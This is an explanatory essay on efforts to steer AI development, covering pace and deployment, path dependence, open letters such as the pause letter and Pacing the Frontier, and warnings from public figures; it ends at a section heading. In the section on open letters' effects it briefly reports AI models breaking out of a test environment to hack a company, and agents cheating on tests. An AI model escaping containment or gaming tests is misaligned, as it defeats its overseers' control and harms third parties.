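# Steering the direction of AI development: who is attempting it and through what channels

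## What steering AI means and who is in a position to do it

Steering AI means trying to change which AI systems people build, how fast they build them or how they use them, without the power to order those changes. Most of this effort is aimed at a few frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These models are programs whose behaviour comes mainly from training on large amounts of data. The people who try to influence the companies range from their own engineers to religious leaders, and most of them can only make some choices easier or harder for the companies.

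### Pace, direction and deployment

Those trying to steer AI may want to change its pace, direction or deployment, and their goal determines whom they have to convince. Pace is how fast AI capabilities grow. Direction is which capabilities and uses developers pursue first or most. Deployment covers who gets a finished system, with what safeguards and on what terms.

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI progress can't be stopped, but that people can influence the order in which things are built, the applications they choose and how the technology is rolled out. "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," he wrote. By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he was also calling for capabilities to grow more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He still opposes a halt, which he describes in *We Must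 Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) as neither feasible nor desirable.

Different people control different parts of the pace of AI development. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) estimates three yearly growth rates from the past decade. Each year, the computing that chips deliver per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on chips grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold. Together, these increase "effective compute" roughly 11-fold a year, which the paper rounds down to ten. If investors held spending flat, effective compute would still grow about 4.5-fold a year, assuming that algorithms kept improving at the old rate with less hardware to test them on, which is doubtful. Even so, a campaign aimed only at investors would probably slow AI considerably but not stop it.

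People can influence the direction of AI development by choosing where to work. Fortune reported that Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, planned to leave it for Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work inside companies. Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US publicly called him a traitor. Mechanize's founders needed nobody's permission, and Elmore could only criticize them.

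Deployment is separate from the pace of development. A company can withhold a model from customers while its own researchers use it to build the next one, so delaying a release may not slow development at all.

### From research agenda to customer

When a frontier company builds a new model, its founders and research leads decide which abilities to aim for and which methods to try. Colleagues can argue with them, and so can the scientists they hope to hire, who have leverage because they have other offers.

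AI development also needs funding. Investors decide what conditions to attach to their money, and boards decide whether to take it. These conditions can have far-reaching effects. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) describe an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI that would cut Microsoft off from the benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. Leaked documents put the threshold for this at $100 billion in profits. Fletcher and Khan suggest that such a clause may reward both firms for delaying any declaration of AGI or keeping its definition vague, regardless of what the technology can do.

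Few firms can supply the computing power for AI development. Chip designers and large cloud companies choose their customers, but governments can overrule them, as the United States does with the export controls that Amodei wants it to keep.

During training, engineers and their managers choose the data, the architecture and the behaviour to reward. Outsiders see little of this, so staff have the best chance to object. Owners and governments also influence how models behave. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points to Chinese models that refuse politically sensitive questions, in line with the country's content rules, and to Elon Musk's description of the chatbot Grok as "anti-woke".

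Safety staff then test the model for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, and executives decide whether the results are bad enough to hold back its release. Outsiders can try to influence this stage too, if the company gives them close access. Anthropic, for example, has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access similar to an employee's.

Executives also decide how to release a model. They may offer it only through the company's own servers, where they can alter or withdraw it, or they may publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the weights after publication. Customers, journalists and regulators have some influence over this decision because revenue and reputation are at stake.

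After an AI system is released, each employer, school or ministry that buys access decides how to use it. Workers can pressure these buyers without dealing with an AI company, as the Writers Guild of America did in 2023 when it demanded protective rules on AI in its industry.

Company leaders therefore decide the agenda, training, testing and release. Outsiders have their main chances to steer AI before training, through money and chips, or once the product is on sale.

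Each group has different means of influence. Researchers supply ideas, and can publish, withhold or criticise them. Founders set a company's purpose and often keep strong influence over its spending. Employees can object from inside or quit, and skilled ones are hard to replace. Philanthropists pay for work that earns little in the market, such as safety research and policy institutes. Investors can attach conditions to their money or refuse to invest. Political donors help elect the legislators who will write AI law. Public figures can reach an audience but usually have few other means of influence. Governments buy and fund AI, and only they can punish those who refuse to comply.

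### From persuasion to compulsion

These methods range from light-touch steering to heavy-handed control. Light-touch steering uses persuasion, example, money, information or incentives, and leaves AI developers free to refuse. Heavy-handed control uses bans, licences, seizure or intrusive surveillance, backed by state penalties. Where a measure falls on this range depends roughly on whether its target can refuse, who sets the rule, and how much surveillance is needed to enforce it.

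| Method | Can the target refuse? | Who sets the rule? | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Yes, at some risk to reputation | Nobody | None |
| Example | Yes, at some risk of losing recruits or customers | The company that goes first | None |
| Money | Yes, by forgoing it | Funder and recipient, by contract | Whatever reporting the contract provides |
| Voluntary disclosure | Yes | The company, or a standard it adopts | Little, though readers need some way to check |
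| Taxes, subsidies, prizes | Yes, at a price | A government or prize-giver | Enough to verify a claim or a tax bill |
| Legal compulsion | Only by accepting penalties or leaving | A legislature or regulator | From reading public reports to constant inside access |

Setting an example is the least obvious of these. Amodei writes that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become "much more interested" in the practice. He calls the wider effect a Race to the Top. His account of how pressure spreads through a labour market is believable, but he heads the company that gets the credit, and he doesn't name the practice, calling it only "X".

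The same measure can be voluntary or required by law. Anthropic chose to take on embedded evaluators. Amodei also wants a law on frontier AI to require them, along with risk assessments, testing and audits, limits on the pace of the frontier, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Some of these duties would need much more monitoring than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a risk assessment, but an inspector would probably have to spend months inside the company to find out how much of its research AI systems are doing.

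In July 2026, two members of the US Congress, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would impose legal duties on AI developers, many of them to disclose information. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require model cards (published descriptions of a model), independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by the developer's size. Pressure on developers can also be strong without a legal requirement. A start-up with only one willing investor is legally free to reject that investor's terms, but may have to close if it does.

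### The Collingridge dilemma

Timing limits every method on the scale. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (reprinted in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*). By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

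Collingridge's example was the motor car, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, people could easily have changed the car's design or use, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today the effects are plain, but changing the car means changing many other technologies that have grown up around it. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into economic life. For an AI model, much of that happens after release, when training is over.

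Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices where they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. By that standard, a company can correct a decision to offer a model through its servers, but not a decision to publish the model's weights. Collingridge also recommended keeping options open, and Genus and Stirling note that a system of many small units keeps more options open than one that depends on a few large units.

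Croy identified a problem with this advice. Correctability costs money, and to decide how much to spend on it, a developer must have some idea of how frequent and how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. Croy's modest solution is that developers should keep some correctable options among those they pursue and adjust their priorities as they learn, since prediction comes in degrees. That seems right for AI, where some dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, are already well understood and others are guesswork. But Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models went in only four years from barely writing one sensible line of code to writing most of the code at the big AI companies, and that political institutions move far more slowly. Lawmakers may therefore have little time to act between learning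 of a harm and finding it entrenched.

### Path dependence

In the 1980s, two economists explained how an early choice becomes hard to undo. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) calls a sequence of events path-dependent when events long past, including accidents, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. His example was the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine by trial and error to stop its typebars from jamming, and the arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs already avoided the jamming.

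Touch typing, which arrived late in that decade and was adapted to Remington's QWERTY keyboard, settled which layout would become standard. Employers had reason to buy the layout that typists knew, and typists had reason to learn the one that employers owned. It was also cheaper for makers to refit a machine than for anyone to retrain a typist. David called the three causes technical interrelatedness, economies of scale and quasi-irreversibility of investment. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY too.

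*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models a choice between two technologies, A and B, that each become more useful as more people adopt them. Half the adopters start out preferring A and half B, and they choose one at a time in random order. For someone who prefers B, A is worth *a* + *sm* and B is worth *b* + *sn*, where *m* and *n* are the numbers who have already chosen A and B, *s* is the gain from each earlier adopter, and *b* is larger than *a*. That person switches to A once A's lead, *m* − *n*, exceeds (*b* − *a*)/*s*. If B starts out worth 10 more and each adopter adds 1, a lead of 11 is enough. From then on everybody picks A and its lead keeps growing. A small subsidy to B could have changed the outcome early on, but the subsidy needed now grows with every adoption.

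Incentives work best before a technology is locked in, and a government that waits may need more forceful measures. Jedlička cites Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a conflict between incompatible railway gauges by statute.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged both the accuracy of the keyboard story and the theory around it, as Lewin (2001) records in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*. David had offered the story as an illustration and left open how much of the world works this way. Arthur's result follows from his assumptions whatever happened to typewriters, but someone still has to show that AI meets them. Jedlička thinks early choices of architecture, training data and open or closed weights will leave lasting traces in later models. His examples mostly show that today's models differ, which is a weaker claim than lock-in. A company can retrain a model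 and a customer can often switch to another, but published weights and billion-dollar data centres look much harder to undo.

### Technological determinism and the reply to it

A determinist would say that all this leaves very little to steer. According to Jedlička, strong technological determinism holds that technology develops by its own internal logic and determines social change. The weak version holds that society and technology influence each other, but that technical momentum has the stronger influence. A determinist would therefore expect that if someone persuades one AI company not to build something, a competitor will build it, so the persuasion changes only who builds it and perhaps when.

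Jedlička grants that determinists are right to insist on hard physical and energy limits, but he answers them with Roland's argument in *War and Technology* (2016) that military technologies were never inevitable. In Roland's view, a technology makes new things possible, but people decide whether to pursue them. They choose whether to invent a technology and later whether to adopt it, and those who want one can hire others to invent it. Fletcher and Khan also reject inevitability, and they look for decisions in AI's history where a small change had large effects later.

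This answer works well for direction and deployment but is less complete on pace. The people who made and bought keyboards in 1985 were "free to choose", as David put it, yet choices that others had made long before still held them to QWERTY. A determinist can therefore admit that people make every decision and still doubt that any one of them, acting alone, could change the outcome much. Joint action is harder for a determinist to dismiss, and Amodei has come to rely on it. In 2025 he called progress "inexorable", but under the plan he published in September 2026, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace together while the United States sought coordination on safety with China.

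## Open letters and joint statements

Open letters and joint statements are the simplest form of joint action. Signing one takes little effort and obliges nobody to do anything, so a letter works only if someone with more power than the signers acts on it. Since 2023, researchers, AI company staff and public figures have issued several about AI. Their requests range from immediately halting AI development to better protecting employees who speak out.

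### From a draft to a politician's speech

A small group usually writes the text of an open letter or joint statement. The best-known example is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), or the pause letter, from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that tries to steer technology away from extreme risks. FLI's staff wrote it in consultation with the heads of several NGOs and AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories learned of the letter only when they were asked to sign.

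Organisers then look for well-known names, which attract reporters and further signers. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that FLI personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry weeks before it published the pause letter. But someone shared the letter on social media before its release, and people maliciously added the names of others who had never signed, so FLI had to tighten its checks.

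A letter is most likely to have influence when someone in power cites it. A politician who wants to regulate an industry has a stronger case when the industry's own scientists have asked for regulation in writing. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, cited a warning about extinction from "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" when she called for a global panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel (ANSA (2023)). Days earlier she had told the G20 it was "telling" that even AI's makers wanted political leaders to regulate it (von der Leyen (2023), in *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*).

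Executives can use a letter in a similar way. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that it "gives some cover to companies for being cautious".

### Five texts compared

| Text | Request | Signatories | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | All AI labs stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, or governments impose a moratorium | Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and 27,565 people in all by 5 May 2023 | No pause, but much official activity on AI safety |
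| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | No specific act: reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton, and hundreds of other experts | Von der Leyen cited it when she proposed a global panel |
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | AI companies drop non-disparagement agreements that cover risks, create an anonymous reporting process, allow criticism about risks, and do not punish staff who go public after other routes fail | Current and former employees of frontier AI companies | California gave some AI whistleblowers legal protection in 2025 |
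| Superintelligence Statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in" | More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from left and right | No ban, though Senator Bernie Sanders called for one in late 2026 |
| Pacing the Frontier, 28 July 2026 | The US government supports an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" | 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies at launch, and 1,324 by 2 August | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and a congressman tied it to his own bill |

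Signature counts can be unreliable. FLI's figure for early May 2023 is 27,565, but Struckman and Kupiec, writing within weeks of that date, put the total above 50,000. A year after the letter, FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, put it at more than 30,000 in *The Pause Letter* (2024). The highest figure may include unverified signatures.

### Who signs which request

These texts suggest that company leaders sign statements about a danger or the need to prepare, but mostly don't sign calls for a stop. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* identifies Musk as the only leader of an AI company to support the pause letter, but FLI's list of signatories also includes Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, which was known for image generators. A freeze on models beyond GPT-4 would have set OpenAI back more than either man.

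Two months later, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, as TIME reported. None of them signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 statement, described the supporters of the ban as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. In 2026, Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

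Right to Warn differs from the pattern in both respects. Its four principles, as recorded in the AI for Less Suffering database, would all restrict how companies treat their own staff, and it was addressed to the companies' leaders.

Five texts are a small sample, and other explanations fit them as well. The pause letter called on the labs to act immediately, whereas *Pacing the Frontier* is a request to a government about tools that may never be used. Leaders may therefore be avoiding immediate costs to their own companies rather than the idea of stopping. The organisers of *Pacing the Frontier* also collected signatures only from employees of frontier companies, which partly explains the number of insiders on the list. Leaders' views can also change. Within two months of signing, Amodei was calling for slower growth in capabilities.

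### The wording of *Pacing the Frontier*

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes a "real risk" that automated AI research will push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. It adds that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, but it does not ask anyone to slow down now.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz identified three choices that widened the letter's appeal: the drafters separated preparing to intervene from intervening, wrote of "pacing" rather than a pause or shutdown, and did not spell out how bad the outcome might be. He thinks the letter is about as strong as it could be without losing its signatories.

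The signers' comments suggest that people with very different views on slowing AI development could accept this wording. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thinks the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. His colleague Vie McCoy is "not in favor of stopping". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) reported that Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

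In October 2025 Dean Ball criticised the Superintelligence Statement, partly because it gave no details of how a ban would work. Nine months later, as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a request to work out how AI development could be slowed. He wrote that he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that people needed "a plan for *how* we will do it".

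A stronger request does not necessarily draw fewer signatures. The call to ban superintelligence drew about forty times as many as *Pacing the Frontier*, but without the support of the people who run the AI companies. Which signatures are more useful depends on whom the letter is meant to persuade. A legislator may care more about bishops and Nobel laureates, while a rival lab will probably care more about a chief scientist.

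Support was uneven even among employees of AI companies. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, a copy of the launch-day list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), has 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the 1,134 entries, 267 are anonymous, which protects the employees but leaves readers relying on the organisers' checks. That evening, Andrew Trask used staff numbers from LinkedIn to estimate that about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, against 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind (reproduced in Mowshowitz). Anthropic's staff may have found it easier to sign because their chief executive had. Employees who did not sign did not necessarily disagree with the statement, since many may never have considered it.

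Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI wrote that AI research may at some point accelerate so much "that the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement". Press accounts list Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, among the signatories, but not Altman or Hassabis. Notebookcheck reports that DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg signed.

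Meta was divided, with its chief scientist signing on the same day that Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026).

Letters can also have competing aims. Four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, a group of companies published a letter defending open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies behind it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign and published its own position instead. OpenAI signed both letters. They don't directly contradict each other, but pacing would be much harder to enforce if anyone could download and modify the strongest models.

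### Why people signed the pause letter

In spring 2023, Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 people connected with the pause letter, nearly all of them early signatories. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the letter's most apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought the letter's request and reasons were both wrong but knew the main names on the list could make a public impact.

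Some signers hoped to give developers an excuse to slow down, and others wanted to push regulators to act or to get the public's attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." The signers all thought AI development was moving too fast, but their worries ranged from misinformation and lost jobs to the poor treatment of workers who label data.

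The sample is small and self-selected, and the interviews took place a month or more after publication, when it was fairly clear that no lab would pause. Some interviewees may have adjusted their memory of what they had expected. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, may have done the same when he told The Guardian (2023), six months after the letter, that he had not expected it to stop companies from building models more powerful than GPT-4. Nine days after the letter, FLI had written in its FAQs that its "central hope" was a pause in which the companies would coordinate on safety. The two statements are compatible, since people often hope for things they don't expect, but the later one makes the failure look smaller.

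The study is still good evidence that the people who sign a letter don't necessarily agree with every sentence in it, even when the list of signatories is long. The comments on *Pacing the Frontier* support the same conclusion.

### What a letter can take credit for

The labs did not pause in 2023. After a year, Aguirre concluded that, if anything, they had sped up. He also listed what governments had done since: President Biden's executive order on AI, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit, and the European Parliament's approval of the EU AI Act.

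That sequence is weak evidence of cause, because the European Commission had proposed the AI Act before ChatGPT existed. In its FAQs, FLI also cited the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which asked US regulators to stop new GPT releases the same week the letter came out. But the center's president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the letter, so the request was hardly an independent response. FLI's better example was UNESCO, which used the letter to urge its member states to move faster on AI ethics.

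Changes in press coverage are also hard to explain. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares how news articles framed AI before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Coverage grew enormously and focused more on danger. The comparison cannot establish causes, and because it divides coverage at the launch, it cannot separate the letter's effect from that of ChatGPT, which had prompted the letter. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited the letter with making it more normal to express deep fears about AI, which seems plausible but is a journalist's judgement.

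The problem is worse for 2026, when several events came close together. In June, Anthropic published research arguing that the world lacked tools to pace AI's acceleration. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) recounts that in July, Hassabis proposed a body to test models before release, and a Chinese company released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that matched the frontier. OpenAI's models then broke out of a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the incident seemed to have caused widespread alarm inside and outside the labs. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared days after the hack.

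In September, the main sponsors of three state AI safety laws appealed for action, citing reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking real companies (New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026)). Such incidents would probably have alarmed legislators even without a letter.

Some effects of *Pacing the Frontier* are easier to trace. OpenAI and Anthropic responded directly with endorsements, which other people can now hold them to. Congressman Ted Lieu tied the statement to a proposed AI "kill-switch" bill. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, used the phrase in its advice to diplomats, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), although Anthropic had been writing about pacing before the statement appeared. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement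 "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Each lab might already have suspected that many people at its rivals shared this concern, but the statement gave it evidence.

The request was addressed to the US government, which was harder to persuade. Gold (2026) reported in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that in September President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". In late November, Senate Democrats were still debating how to set limits in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

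### Criticisms and replies

Critics of the pause letter asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. FLI answered that most researchers accept the total computation used in training as a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to systems trained with more than a set amount. That was workable, but the letter should have stated the amount.

*Pacing the Frontier* was deliberately vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had signed the pause letter, called it "softpedaling". He complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the replacement of humanity, and that readers would assume the milder meaning. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but defended it as necessary to get the signatures. Scott Alexander, a blogger, had made a related defence of the Superintelligence Statement, arguing that agreement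 on a goal motivates people to work out the details. Soares's objection is still serious, because a government could meet the 2026 request by funding a modest research programme and doing nothing more.

Other critics suspect self-interest. Some accused the pause letter's signatories of exaggerating what current models could do, which helps the people selling them. FLI replied that AI systems already competed with humans at a wide range of tasks, and that if it was even possibly right about where they were heading, the consequences would be profound. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, instead called the letter "virtue signaling" and thought its authors had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

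*Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports another objection, that some signatories ran AI companies and could have paused on their own. The paper groups the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk together as "the Pause letters". This is confusing because the heads of the leading labs signed only the Statement, which did not call for a pause.

The objection applies better to *Pacing the Frontier*. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive. *Pacing the Frontier* answers that competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves, and the signers' request for an international effort at least partly answers him. Competition explains why a lab might not stop, but not why the labs couldn't start designing coordination mechanisms themselves, which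 Schulman said he would like them to do before the government got involved.

According to *Measuring the Machine*, the most common criticism of the letters in 2023 was that they neglected harms AI was already causing. FLI replied that people can be concerned about both present and future harms, and that it had supported the EU AI Act and US action against misleading claims about AI. The pause letter mentions propaganda and lost jobs, and many of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed cared more about such problems than about extinction. The Statement on AI Risk is harder to defend on this point, since its single sentence mentions no danger from AI except extinction.

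## Well-known individuals who warn, and what warnings do to public opinion

A joint letter can contain only what all its signers will accept, which for the Statement on AI Risk was one sentence. An individual can give a numerical estimate of the danger, criticise a company by name or ask for something most colleagues would refuse to sign. But an individual also needs a reason to be heard. Some have scientific achievements, and people who have left an AI company can also say that they no longer depend on it. Religious leaders have moral authority, and a popular author may reach readers who ignore experts.

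Most of these people hope to worry the public, or their own profession, enough to put pressure on companies and governments. Researchers have measured how warnings change what people believe, but it is much harder to show that those beliefs influenced a law or a company's decision.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton helped develop neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for that work. He left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI, according to Fortune (2025). His departure made him famous well beyond his field. Fortune (2023) reported him saying that he had received a request to talk every two minutes since announcing it.

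He gave up less than that story suggests. He told Zhao (2025) that he was 75 when he left and had always planned to retire. Still, he no longer has an employer to protect, and he has criticised Google for reversing its position on military uses of AI.

Hinton wants strict regulation. At a 2026 conference in Geneva, he objected to the idea that regulation is merely a brake and compared unregulated AI to a speeding car with no steering wheel, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Unregulated AI like speeding with no steering wheel* (2026). He also wants AI companies to devote about a third of their computing power to safety research. A demand this specific gives reporters something to check, but when CBS News asked several labs how much they devote now, none gave a number.

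Yoshua Bengio, who advised on the pause letter, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned review of the evidence by scientists. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, he, Hinton and other researchers asked companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. A year later he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. If it works, developers will have an alternative to autonomous agents, although customers may still prefer a product that can act for them.

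The prizes Hinton and Bengio won are good evidence that they understand neural networks, but weaker evidence that they can forecast what societies will do with the technology. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, dismisses the danger of extinction.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's book

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for the general public, and it became a New York Times bestseller. They argue that because developers train AI models instead of writing their behaviour line by line, they cannot choose exactly which goals a model ends up with. They say a superintelligence whose goals differed even slightly from ours would have uses for the resources people need to live, and nobody could stop it from taking them.

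Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce strange goals, and they think the decisive test comes only once, when a system is already powerful enough to win. Much depends on whether they are right about the goals, and whether developers will be able to learn from mistakes in weaker systems first.

They therefore want governments to agree to halt the race to superintelligence worldwide, monitor large collections of advanced chips, and be prepared to use force against a data centre that defies the agreement. A politician only half convinced by the argument would be unlikely to support such heavy-handed control, though the demand may make milder proposals look moderate.

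### Pope Leo XIV

Pope Leo XIV claims no technical expertise, but he leads a church of about 1.4 billion people. He devoted his first encyclical, or formal letter of Catholic teaching, to AI. *Magnifica Humanitas*, published on 25 May 2026, warns that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) notes that he signed it 135 years to the day after Leo XIII signed *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical on labour in industrial society.

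The encyclical called for robust regulation and asked developers to put the common good before profit. In October the Pope told AI researchers at the Vatican that the principles were already known, and that the "most urgent" challenge was to identify international institutions to put them into practice, according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). He wanted shared standards, independent oversight and a way to challenge decisions and remedy harm. He also said nobody should give machines legal status or leave life-or-death decisions to them. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, co-sponsored the meeting.

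The Vatican also has direct access to the industry. Church leaders have been meeting executives from firms such as Google and LinkedIn for nearly a decade, according to *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), from the US bishops' conference (USCCB). Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's launch. This access lets the Pope make his case to the people who build AI, but it also lets a company associate itself with his message without accepting any of his requests.

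The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) likened Pope Leo's encyclical to Pope Francis's stand on climate change. Nan Li and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after Francis published his climate encyclical in 2015. Liberals who had heard of it were more concerned about the climate than other liberals, but conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics tended to see the Pope as less credible on the subject. People chose whether to follow the news, so the surveys don't prove that the encyclical caused the split. Leo may do better if AI divides Americans less clearly along party lines.

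### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to AI companies' aims in their subject. Terence Tao, one of the 25, posted their declaration on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). It appeared a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their*). Although the declaration is a joint text, its authority comes from the 25 individuals, who know better than almost anyone what solving a famous problem is worth.

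The medallists accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields, but they object to companies using those problems as a benchmark. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem had usually found new ideas, and other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the proof until students could learn it from a textbook. A company that wants only the answer can skip that work and announce a solution before anyone has written it up properly, isolated the new methods or credited earlier research. The medallists fear that a growing mass of "true/false" statements will replace understanding, and that mathematicians will stop passing ideas on to one another.

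They were trying to change the direction of AI development, and their complaint would apply even if AI were perfectly safe. They urged companies, mathematicians and society at large to address the problem, but did not say what companies should do. A company could start by delaying each announcement until the proof was properly written up. The main drawback would be the risk that a rival announced first.

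Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) reports that more than 7,000 people had signed the statement by 18 September. In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the objections "will not age well". He argued that ideas of proof and understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, already runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb.

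Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign the medallists' letter. Gowers (2026) explained in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* that many mathematicians, himself included, care most about solving problems and value understanding as a means to that end. He did not want to tell them their temperament was wrong. His argument weakens the medallists' claim that understanding is the primary goal of mathematics, but it doesn't address their complaints about rushed announcements and missing credit.

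Gowers also disclosed that OpenAI gives him free early access to its models but has never paid him. Independence mattered even more to the 42 mathematicians of the Royal Society who wrote to the society's president about existential risk that month, partly to answer the suspicion that such warnings are company hype. Tao supported them but was ineligible to sign because he had collaborated with the AI industry, as he notes in his introduction to Green (2026), *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*.

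### Andreessen, LeCun and Gebru

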